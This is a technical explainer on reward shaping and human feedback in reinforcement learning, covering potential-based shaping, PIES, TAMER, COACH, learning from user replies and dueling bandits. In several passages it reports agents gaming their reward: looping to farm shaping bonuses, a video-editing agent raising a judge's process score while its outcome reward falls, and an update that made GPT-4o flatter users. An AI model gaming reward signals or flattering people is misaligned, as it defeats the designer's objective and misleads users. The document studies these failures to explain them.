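$$\Phi(s,a)\leftarrow\Phi(s,a)+\beta\big[-R^\dagger(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)\big]$$

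The number $\beta$ sets the size of each update. Once the table has settled, the bracket averages zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma\Phi(s',a')]-\Phi(s,a)=R^\dagger(s,a)$$

The left side is the average potential-based bonus, so on average the agent receives the adviser's feedback in a form that seems to guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. Because the potential depends on actions, the agent ought to add a correction back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that this correction is the initial table $\Phi_0$, so the agent can ignore it if the table starts at zero.

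The experiments seemed to support the method. In a 20-by-20 grid, the adviser gave 1 point for every move right or down, towards the goal in the bottom right corner. An agent that received these points directly got worse during training as it learned to collect them by moving in loops. An agent that received the converted points learned faster than one without advice. The method also performed best on the cart-pole task, in which the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart.

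If the converted bonus equals $R^\dagger$ on average, the agent is training on $R+R^\dagger$ on average, which can change the optimal policy. So for arbitrary feedback, the bonus cannot both equal $R^\dagger$ on average and always leave the optimal policy unchanged.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the mistake. The original derivation holds only for the first state and action the agent visits. The right correction at time $t$ is the current table $\Phi_t(s,a)$. The original method failed to converge to the optimal policy in a 2-by-2 grid where the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal, and more exploration did not help. The good results of 2015 had come from experiments with good advice, which could not reveal the error.

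Adding back $\Phi_t$ restored the guarantee, but even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The agent trains the table on the negative of the feedback, so positive feedback steadily lowers the table's values. The value the agent adds back is therefore lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards, and the difference discourages the recommended action.

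Behboudian and colleagues then proposed *policy invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES, which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns $Q$ from base rewards only, learns $\Phi$ from the feedback as before, and chooses the action that maximises

$$Q_t(s,a)-\xi_t\Phi_t(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi_t$ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0 over $C$ episodes. After that, the agent learns as it would without advice and has the same guarantees, whatever the adviser said. PIES found the optimal policy in the small grid despite the bad advice, and it sped up learning in the large grid and on cart-pole when the advice was good. But the best setting in the small grid was $C=5$ for the bad adviser and $C=50$ for the good one, so it helps to know how far to trust the advice before tuning the method. PIES is safe because the weight on the feedback eventually reaches 0, so it does not make arbitrary feedback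 safe to keep in the reward permanently.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent can get the effect of a fixed potential over states without any bonus. The result holds for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects an entry after every step, and for related methods.

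One learner starts with the table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the bonus. A second starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives only base rewards. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections. In the world with states A and B, suppose $Q_0$ is zero everywhere and both learners move from A to B. The first receives a bonus of 0.9 and its estimate for B is zero, so its error is 0.9. The second receives no reward, but its initial estimate for B is 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9, so its error is also 0.9.

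The proof repeats this argument step by step. The two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state, so both learners choose each action with the same probability under any rule that depends only on differences between the actions' estimates. The common rules meet this condition, including always taking the action with the highest estimate.

This result makes feedback harder to distinguish from the algorithm, because adding a bonus based on a reviewer's opinion can produce the same behaviour as changing the learner's initial estimates. The information test still distinguishes them, because it depends on where the potential came from. A potential from a person who knows where the goal lies gives the learner information it could not have computed, while one that the learner computes from its own past rewards adds no new information. In either case, the potential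 serves as a first guess about how to earn the base reward, and the learner corrects it with enough experience.

Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during training. It fails because a table of initial values cannot include judgments the reviewer has not yet made. Feedback given through a changing potential can therefore steer exploration throughout training without changing the best policy.

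A similar result holds for policy-gradient learners, which may have no table to initialise. If every action is credited with all the reward that follows it, shaping with a terminal potential of zero turns the return $G_t$ into $G_t-\Phi(s_t)$. The potential therefore acts as a baseline. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can make the gradient estimates more or less noisy, depending on how well it is chosen.

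### Speed and finite training

People usually shape rewards to speed up learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the aim as turning a sparse reward into a dense one to speed up convergence. The theorem does not guarantee faster convergence, because it concerns only which policy is optimal.

A good potential can make learning much faster. If $\Phi$ equals the value of each state under the best policy, the shaped value of every state is zero and the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Potentials of this kind cut learning time substantially.

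Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and initial estimates shows why a poor potential wastes time. Researchers already knew that when an agent must search for a goal, estimates that start too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. Adding the same positive constant to the potential of every state except the final ones can therefore change the search time, even though the ranking of those states stays the same.

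The theorem also doesn't guarantee that shaped and unshaped agents will perform equally well when training stops. They try different actions and collect different data, so after any finite number of steps one may have found the goal while the other has not. With a neural network, one may also settle on a mediocre policy while the other finds a better one.

### Language models

Potential-based shaping has no effect in the standard setup for language models, where the complete answer is one action. The episode ends after that action, so every answer to a given prompt receives the same bonus, $0-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, and GRPO cancels it exactly by subtracting the group's mean reward. Shaping can make a difference only if the algorithm divides the answer into steps and gives them different credit.

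Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a step reward that has the form of potential-based shaping, although they do not present it that way. They cut each answer to a mathematics problem at five points, had the model write four continuations from each cut, and used the share of correct continuations to estimate the chance of success. Each segment's credit was the change in that estimate, so the estimate served as the potential, with $\gamma=1$. The estimates were based only on final answers, so the potential contained no new information.

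After equally many updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 1.5 percentage points higher with this reward than with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations made up 91 per cent of the generated text. With equal amounts of generated text, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the shaped version made 50, and the shaped version scored 14.3 points lower. With equal training time, it scored 7.8 points lower. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points, respectively. The experiments used small models, but they show how a potential can improve each update and still give worse results for the same amount of generated text or training time.

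Singh and colleagues credited each segment's change in potential only to the tokens in that segment. This makes sense when the potential is the model's true chance of success, because the expected change is then the segment's advantage. With an arbitrary potential, such as a reviewer's score for the draft so far, the theorem no longer applies under this scheme, because the telescoping sum requires each action to be credited with all later bonuses as well as its own. A model credited only for the immediate rise in the score learns to write lines that raise it, because the later deduction doesn't count against those lines.

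The terminal condition also matters for bonuses that score a finished piece of reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, used 103,000 pairs of solutions with correct final answers to train a model that scores reasoning. They used the score as an extra reward in reinforcement learning, with gains of up to 3.9 per cent. Such a score varies between responses, so by Grześ's argument it can change which policy is best if it stays in the total reward when the response ends.

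Other work builds or learns the shaping function automatically. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to supply the potential. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping function to a reward model trained on human preferences, and cites the potential-based form as the condition for leaving the best policy unchanged. Because that reward model is an estimate of what people want, invariance would preserve the policy that is best under the estimate, even where the estimate is wrong.

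Many bonuses used in practice are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that the rewards its language models wrote have no such guarantee; they lacked the discount correction and could include penalties for standing still. Even a bonus given once for reaching a milestone can change which policy is best. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robotics relied on direct bonuses without the invariance property. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

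*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) illustrates the risk, and a remedy similar to PIES, with a video-editing experiment. A judge scored the agent's individual turns, and training added this process reward to the outcome reward with a fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, and the agent reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than with the fixed weight. Unlike PIES, this schedule changes the reward itself early in training, but under both methods later training depends only on the original objective.

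### Protecting the wrong objective

Invariance is very useful when the base reward is right but sparse, because a mistaken reviewer can slow the learner down but cannot change which policy is best. But if the base reward is wrong, the best policy under that reward may be bad by the target objective, and it will still be best after shaping, however well the reviewer understands the target.

In the median example with only odd-length tests, a program that always returns the middle entry earns 1, and so does a correct program with an extra branch for even lengths. A reviewer who wants the branch assigns a potential of 0.5 to any draft that contains it and 0 to any other. If each line is a step and there is no discounting, the correct program gains 0.5 when the model writes the branch and loses 0.5 when the episode ends. Both programs still earn 1 in total, so the reviewer's feedback does not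 affect which program is best, even though it was right.

PIES eventually has the same limitation. While $\xi_t$ is large, the agent may follow the reviewer and write the branch, but once the weight reaches zero, keeping the branch earns no extra reward. If the branch reduced the base reward even slightly, for example through a length penalty, continued training would remove it.

To repair the base reward, the designer has to give up invariance. In the median example, letting the finished program keep its potential of 0.5 instead of resetting it to zero would be enough. The correct program would then earn 1.5 and the flawed one 1. But the reviewer's score would also become part of the objective, so a reviewer who wrongly preferred the flawed program could reverse that order.

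## What a person's approval of an action means

Adding a reviewer's score to the reward takes for granted that the score is a reward. But when a person watches a robot turn left and presses a button marked "good", the press can mean several things, and the learner should respond differently to each. Researchers have built training methods on three readings:

| Reading | What "good" means | What the learner should do | If the praise tapers off |
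|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The learner has received something worth having | Collect as much praise as possible over time | The action has become less valuable |
| Label | This was the right action in this state | Take the action whenever the state recurs | Nothing has changed |
| Relative judgement | This was better than what the learner usually does | Take the action more often than before | The learner already does it reliably |

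The readings imply the same action when the learner makes a single choice, such as which of two levers to press, but they differ when one action leads to another.

### Circling for praise

Suppose a dog must learn to follow a six-step path to a house without crossing a flower bed. Its owner praises each correct step (+0.5, or +1 for the last step, which ends the lesson) and scolds each step onto the flowers (−0.5). After three correct steps, the dog can turn back through the bed and get two scoldings. It then earns another 0.5 for stepping out at the start of the path, because leaving the bed is correct. Each lap brings four praises and two scoldings, a net gain of 1.

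A learner that adds up the feedback without discounting never goes home, because one more lap always adds 1 and the final treat is still available afterwards. With $\gamma=0.99$, circling forever is worth about 17.0 and going straight home only 3.4. With $\gamma=0.9$, going home is worth more, at 2.6 compared with 2.0 for circling. With $\gamma=0$, the learner considers only the next piece of feedback and follows the path.

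People do reward such laps. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to judge 24 separate moves by virtual dogs in a similar task, on a scale from a mild shock (-1) to treats (+1). A six-step loop through the garden earned a total of 1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. They believed that dogs take the future into account, since 92 per cent said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

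Trainers also lean towards praise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that 45 of 46 trainers in earlier experiments gave more positive than negative feedback, including several whose Tetris-playing agents often cleared less than one line per game. They used models of 19 trainers' feedback as the reward in the mountain car task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. With no discounting ($\gamma=1$), all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, even though the agents collected more predicted praise than with $\gamma=0$.

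Those trainers had taught an agent that ignored future feedback, so they had no reason to avoid loops. In a second experiment, 42 people trained agents that used one of five discount factors between 0 and 1 during the training itself. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting feedback models contained a loop with positive total feedback.

Trainers also don't reliably fix the problem once they see it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 180 people trained virtual dogs that ran on six different algorithms. People taught all the dogs to stay on the path, but they could teach the whole task, including entering the house, only to dogs that treated feedback as a sign of the right action. Dogs that maximised feedback kept exploiting the praise for intermediate steps, and those that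 planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error.

In simulations, the reward-maximising dogs all learned the task from an artificial teacher that punished wrong turns and gave reward only when they reached the house, but the human trainers didn't teach that way.

### Predicting approval instead of adding it up

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", avoids the loops by giving up the sum. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had the agent learn a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of the feedback a trainer would give, and then choose the action with the highest prediction:

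$$a=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

This amounts to treating approval as a reward with $\gamma=0$. The justification is that a person who approves of a move has usually considered where it leads, so approval already resembles a long-term value, and adding later approvals would count the future twice. In Tetris, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game and learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a trainer.

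TAMER does not use the base reward, so its performance depends on the trainer's standards. In mountain car, many agents that learned from the base reward eventually outperformed TAMER. Knox and Stone therefore tested eight ways to combine human feedback with the base reward in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). The base reward was -1 for every time step before the car reached the top. They used two feedback models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19, and added each to a standard algorithm that learns $Q$ from base rewards.

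| How the predicted feedback enters | Duration | Total base reward over 500 episodes, compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward | Fades | Higher |
| Given to the learner as an extra input | Permanent | Lower |
| Used as the initial values of $Q$ | Start only | No consistent gain |
| Added to $Q$ everywhere | Permanent | Higher |
| Offered as an extra action, "do what the trainer would like best" | Permanent | Higher with the best trainer, much lower with the typical one |
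| Added to $Q$ only when choosing an action | Fades | Highest |
| Allowed to choose some of the actions outright | Fades | Second highest |
| Converted into a potential-based bonus | Permanent | Little effect |

The three fading methods all did well, so part of their success may come from the fading rather than from where the feedback was applied. But two of them differ mainly in where they apply it, and with the same rate of fading, the agent earned more total reward when feedback affected only its choice of action than when feedback was added to the reward. PIES later also used feedback to influence actions and left the reward unchanged. Knox and Stone suggest that the potential-based bonus had little effect because approval reflects a comparison of the actions available in a state and carries little information about which states are good.

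The combinations worked best when the initial values of $Q$ were low, although the algorithm alone worked best when they were high. High initial values can only fall as the agent gains experience, so steering the agent towards good actions made those actions look worse than untried ones.

Fading makes sense under Knox and Stone's premise that the base reward is "flawless by definition" and only the trainer makes mistakes. If the reward is flawed too, fading also discards the trainer's corrections, as it does in PIES.

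### Approval as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treated approval as a label. Suppose the trainer's verdict on an action is correct with probability $C$, independently each time, and the action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback. If it is right, the probability of a particular series of $m$ approvals and $n$ disapprovals is $C^m(1-C)^n$. If it is wrong, the probability is $(1-C)^m C^n$. By Bayes' rule, only the difference $d=m-n$ matters, and the probability that the action is right is

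$$\frac{C^d}{C^d+(1-C)^d}$$

With $C=0.8$ and $d=3$, this is $0.512/(0.512+0.008)$, or about 0.985. Thirteen approvals and ten disapprovals give the same result as three approvals and no disapprovals. With $C=0.55$, three net approvals give only 0.65, and it takes 21 to reach 0.985.

To choose among several actions, Griffith and colleagues assume that exactly one is right in each state and give each action $a$ the weight

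$$\pi_F(a)\propto C^{d_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}d_j}$$

They then multiply this by $\pi_R(a)$, the probability that the action is best according to the learner's own experience of the base reward. Suppose a state has two actions. From experience, the first has a probability of 0.9 of being best, and the second has three net approvals from a trainer with $C=0.8$. The combined policy takes the second action about 88 per cent of the time. If further experience raises the first action's probability to 0.999, the combined policy takes it about 94 per cent of the time. The feedback is never added to the reward, so the learner gains no reward by circling.

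Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer. They measured improvement over learning without feedback as a share of the highest possible reward. When the trainer always responded and was always right, policy shaping improved results by 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward improved them by 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer responded half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, policy shaping did best in Frogger, but a method that added the feedback to $Q$ only when choosing actions did better in Pac-Man.

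Griffith and colleagues also saw circling when they added feedback to the reward. The Frogger agent could get stuck in endless loops unless they kept the feedback small, and Pac-Man moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost approached.

The tests matched the method's assumptions. The simulated trainer's mistakes were random and independent. Where a state had several equally good actions, the experimenters penalised all but one of them in the base reward. But a person who misunderstands the task repeats the same mistake, and the formula counts each repetition as new evidence. A reviewer who wrongly believes that every median is the middle entry of the sorted list will approve the flawed line every time, so $d$ will keep growing.

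### Praise that depends on the learner

TAMER and policy shaping assume that a trainer's opinion of an action in a given state stays the same throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Participants first watched the dog behave badly, passably or well for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from -50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, -18.3 if passable and -10.8 if good.

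A fixed reward function assigns one number to each state and action, so it cannot fit these ratings. The designer could make it fit by including the dog's past behaviour in the state, but that might create a new loop, in which a learner that maximised praise could get more of it by repeatedly behaving badly on purpose and then improving.

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ changes with the learner's policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about 1 when the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about -1 once it nearly always takes the best. A trainer who judges by advantage therefore praises the middle action while it improves on the learner's usual choice and objects to it later. Praise for the best action also shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it.

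MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH, or "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", on this reading. It puts the trainer's feedback $f_t$ directly into the policy gradient in place of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha f_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is ordinary policy-gradient learning and converges to a local optimum of the trainer's objective. The trainer can leave out the baseline or use a different one without changing the average update.

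The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual, adequate route has an advantage of about zero, but participants gave these dogs clearly negative ratings. They may have judged the dogs partly against the behaviour they wanted and partly against past behaviour.

The difference between the readings also affects how a trained robot behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With TAMER, the robot correctly stayed still when it saw both objects, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. The earlier training had used many rapid rewards, so the single reward lowered TAMER's prediction for staying below its prediction for moving. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the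 action more likely.

COACH also learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each, though the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked. Policy shaping also handles changing standards poorly. If a trainer approves of a stopgap four times, then disapproves of it four times once the learner can do better, $d$ returns to zero and the formula treats the stopgap as equally likely to be right or wrong.

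MacGlashan and colleagues did not test COACH with a base reward but expected that it could easily be extended to use one. The natural way would be to add the trainer's judgement to the advantage, where the learner does not sum it over future steps.

### Replies from users of deployed assistants

People who use AI assistants rarely score each answer, but they often react to it in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such reactions into relative judgements. Let $x$ be the conversation so far and $y$ the model's answer. The same model calculates the probability of each token of $y$ twice. For the $i$-th token, $p_i$ is the usual probability and $q_i$ is the probability with the user's next message in view. The log of their ratio serves as the token's advantage:

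$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

One of their examples is a user who asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of a surplus word from 0.4 to 0.1, the word's advantage is about -1.39 and training makes the word less likely. When the user changes the subject, for example by asking for 27 times 4, the probabilities hardly move and the advantages are close to zero. The advantages also shrink once the model answers as the user wants, as praise does in COACH.

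The model infers the advantage for each word from the user's feedback, whereas in COACH the person supplies that number. If the model misinterprets a complaint, the resulting advantage is misleading.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When trained on an unfiltered sample of conversations, Qwen3-8B made smaller gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

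The users in these conversations were replying to older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those models' answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. The log ratio avoids this problem because it compares two predictions by the model being trained, but the users' complaints are still about how a different model behaves.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied whether models learn more from the content of a user's reaction than from only whether it was positive or negative. The content helped on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones.

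The relative reading also suits preferences that change. In simulations by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-4B adapted to a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, it beat its original version in over 85 per cent of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted again. Another model, Qwen3-8B, both played the user and judged the results, so real users may be harder to please.

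Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical link to what the user wants. If users choose their replies according to a hidden reward $r$, and the model updates on those replies by Bayes' rule, the average advantage of a whole answer is

$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

They interpret this as implicitly maximising the user's reward, and they stress that the assumptions are idealised. But $Z$ depends on the answer $y$, so it does not cancel out as a baseline would. Under the same assumptions, the expression measures how much an answer changes what the user is likely to write next. An answer that reliably provoked one particular complaint would therefore also score well. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this derivation.

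A single message can also contain several judgements. A user might reply to the median program, "This is wrong for even lengths. Could you add comments for a beginner? Also, write me a poem." In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model splits such a message into parts and checks whether every valid answer to the original request must satisfy each part. The correction meets this test, so it changes the model's default behaviour. The request for comments describes only some valid answers, so it trains a separate component that decides when such a refinement is appropriate. The poem is a new request and leads to no update. In effect, the method treats the correction as a label that holds for everyone and the request for comments as a judgement tied to its context.

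None of these methods ensures that the user wants what the designer wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method does not distinguish honest corrections from manipulative replies, and that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers by replying repeatedly. Well-meaning users can cause problems too, as OpenAI found in 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. A user who has tried the median program only on lists of odd length may thank the assistant for it, and training on that approval can reinforce the program's mistake on lists of even length.

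## Preferences beside reward: evidence about one goal or a second goal

A reviewer who can't say how good a program is can often say which of two programs is better. *Comparison feedback* consists of such choices, either between two complete attempts or between two segments of behaviour. To combine it with a base reward, the designer needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual rule is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each attempt $y$ has a hidden value $r(y)$ and that the reviewer prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

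$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{\beta r(y_1)}}{e^{\beta r(y_1)}+e^{\beta r(y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistent the reviewer is. At $\beta=0$ every choice is a coin toss, and at a very large $\beta$ the reviewer almost always picks the better attempt.

Suppose the median program that is off by one place is worth 2, the program that returns the mean is worth 0, and $\beta=1$. The reviewer then prefers the first program with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. If the gap were 1, the probability would be 0.73. Learning does this calculation in reverse. If a reviewer chose the first program 88 times out of 100, the estimated gap is $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2. In practice, a neural network computes the values, and training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

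### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula uses only differences in value, so adding 100 to the value of both programs doesn't change the predictions. Doubling every value while halving $\beta$ doesn't change them either.

Skalse and colleagues showed that if $\beta$ is known and the reviewer compares segments of every length, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step except those that can never happen. The reviewer can compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0, and the rate of preferring the step reveals its reward.

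Comparisons between complete episodes reveal less about the reward. They can't distinguish a reward from the same reward plus a potential-based bonus if the potential is equal in all starting states, because the bonus then shifts every episode's total reward by the same amount. They also don't determine the rewards in situations the agent can't reach.

A reviewer who never makes mistakes can reveal less about the strength of a preference than one who sometimes does. Suppose a robot can take a safe route or a risky one. The safe route is worth either 1 or 2, and the risky route leads with equal chances to an outcome worth 3 or one worth 0. The risky route is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than a safe route worth 1 but worse than one worth 2. An error-free reviewer ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases. A reviewer with $\beta=1$ would prefer the safe outcome to the worthless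 one 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1, and 88 per cent if it is worth 2. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how strong the preference is, though Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Asking the reviewer to choose between the safe route and the gamble itself would also show which route is better.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless for choosing a policy. Adding the potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Unknown rewards in unreachable situations matter only if the environment changes, for example when a robot trained in a simulator moves to a real kitchen and can do things that no comparison covered.

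The unknown scale does matter when the learned values are added to a base reward. Suppose the tests give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the learned values put a tidy program that fails 0.5 above an untidy one that passes. The sum favours the program that passes. If all the learned values are three times as large, the sum favours the one that fails. When $\beta$ is unknown, both sets of values fit the comparisons equally well, so the designer needs other information to decide how much weight to give preferences relative to test results.

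### One goal or two

The right value for that exchange rate depends on why there are two signals. The base reward and the preferences may be two noisy measurements of one hidden objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a reward function that a designer wrote by hand for particular training situations as an observation about what the designer wants. Alternatively, the two signals may measure separate things the designer wants, such as speed and readability.

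The difference can change which program the designer should choose. Suppose an automatic test scores program A above program B, and a reviewer prefers B. If both are judging overall quality, their reliability decides the matter. Let the test rank a pair correctly 70 per cent of the time and the reviewer 90 per cent, with independent errors and no prior reason to favour either program. The odds for B are

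$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 3.9$$

so B is better with a probability of about 79 per cent. If two further runs of the test also favour A, the odds for A become $(0.7/0.3)^3/9\approx 1.4$, and the designer should switch to A.

Now suppose the test measures speed, the reviewer judges readability, and the designer cares more about readability. B is the right choice whether the test is run once or three times, because the extra runs only confirm that A is faster, which the reviewer did not dispute.

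Preferences and reward can be combined in a weighted sum whether they measure one goal or two, so the two cases are easy to confuse in code. If they measure one goal, the weights reflect each signal's reliability, which the designer can estimate by checking the signal against cases with a known answer. If there are two goals, the weights reflect the importance of each goal, which these checks can't determine. The designer must then choose the weights some other way, or may prefer to set a minimum standard for one goal instead of using a weighted sum.

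If preferences and reward still disagree after thousands of measurements, that suggests they reflect two goals, because independent errors average out with more data. But a systematic error can also cause persistent disagreement. For example, a test suite that contains only lists of odd length repeats the same error however often it runs.

### Rewards and duels in one bandit problem

*Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out how much a learner gains from having both reward and preferences when the two share a goal. It does this for the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem, the *bandit*, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options and its choices have no later consequences.

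In each round, the learner picks one option and sees a reward of 0 or 1. It also picks a pair of options and sees which one wins a comparison, called a *duel*. Option $k$ has an average reward $\mu_k$ and beats option $\ell$ with probability $\nu_{k,\ell}$. The only assumption linking rewards to duels is that, in any pair, the option with the higher average reward wins more than half of the duels. Both signals therefore give the same ranking of the options, but they need not match in any other way.

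*Regret* is the total loss from not having chosen the best option every time. Call the best option 1, and write $\Delta_k^R=\mu_1-\mu_k$ for the reward gap of option $k$ and $\Delta_k^D=\nu_{1,k}-\tfrac12$ for its duel gap. If the learner picks option $k_t$ and the pair $(i_t,j_t)$ in round $t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\alpha\,\Delta^R_{k_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\Delta^D_{i_t}+\Delta^D_{j_t}}{2}\Big]$$

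where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, says how much a bad choice costs in each kind of feedback.

To rule out an inferior option with a gap of $\Delta$, a learner must try it roughly $\log T/\Delta^2$ times, at a cost of $\Delta$ each time, which comes to $\log T/\Delta$. Small gaps are therefore expensive. Wang and colleagues prove that evidence from rewards and duels adds up towards the amount required. Because cost and evidence both grow in proportion to the number of tries, the cheapest plan for each option gets all its evidence from whichever source costs less. In its simplified form, their lower bound says that for large $T$ any consistently good algorithm has a regret of at least

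$$C\log T\sum_{k\neq 1}\min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{\Delta_k^R},\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\Delta_k^D}\Big\}$$

for some constant $C$. This form assumes that the most informative opponent for each inferior option is the best option, which Wang and colleagues describe as usual in applications.

Here is the bound for two inferior options with $\alpha=0.5$, leaving out $C$ and $\log T$:

| | Reward gap | Duel gap | Cost of ruling it out by rewards | Cost of ruling it out by duels |
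|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Option 3 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.25 | 25 |

A learner that runs separate algorithms for rewards and duels incurs all four costs, which total about 38. The lower bound is 2.9, because the minimum cost is 1.7 for option 2 and 1.25 for option 3.

The saving is so large here because each signal is strong where the other is weak. This couldn't happen under a Bradley-Terry model whose hidden values are the average rewards, because a larger reward gap would always mean a larger duel gap. For small gaps, $\Delta^D$ would be about $\beta\Delta^R/4$, so the same signal would be more efficient for every option.

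Wang and colleagues offer two algorithms. *Elimination fusion* keeps a single list of candidates, samples them evenly with both kinds of feedback, and strikes an option off as soon as either kind shows with enough confidence that it is inferior. Its regret grows at most in proportion to

$$\log T\sum_{k\neq1}\frac{\alpha\Delta_k^R+(1-\alpha)\Delta_k^D}{\max\{(\Delta_k^R)^2,\;(\Delta_k^D)^2/K\}}$$

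The numerator contains both gaps because the algorithm keeps incurring regret from both kinds of feedback until it eliminates an option. The division by $K$ is a known weakness of elimination with duels. In the example, the sum is about 7 with three options, but with 100 options the term for option 2 alone would be 70.

*Decomposition fusion* tries to explore each option with the cheaper signal only. The obstacle is that the learner doesn't know the gaps, and so doesn't know which signal is cheaper. Standard algorithms also need good estimates for every option, whereas a learner that followed the ideal plan would have good reward estimates for some options and good duel estimates for others. Wang and colleagues get round this by keeping two overlapping lists, based on how much evidence each signal has produced so far, and by choosing at random which signal to explore with. In each round,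 one signal investigates a doubtful option while the other is spent on the option that currently looks best. The probability of exploring by duels is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$$

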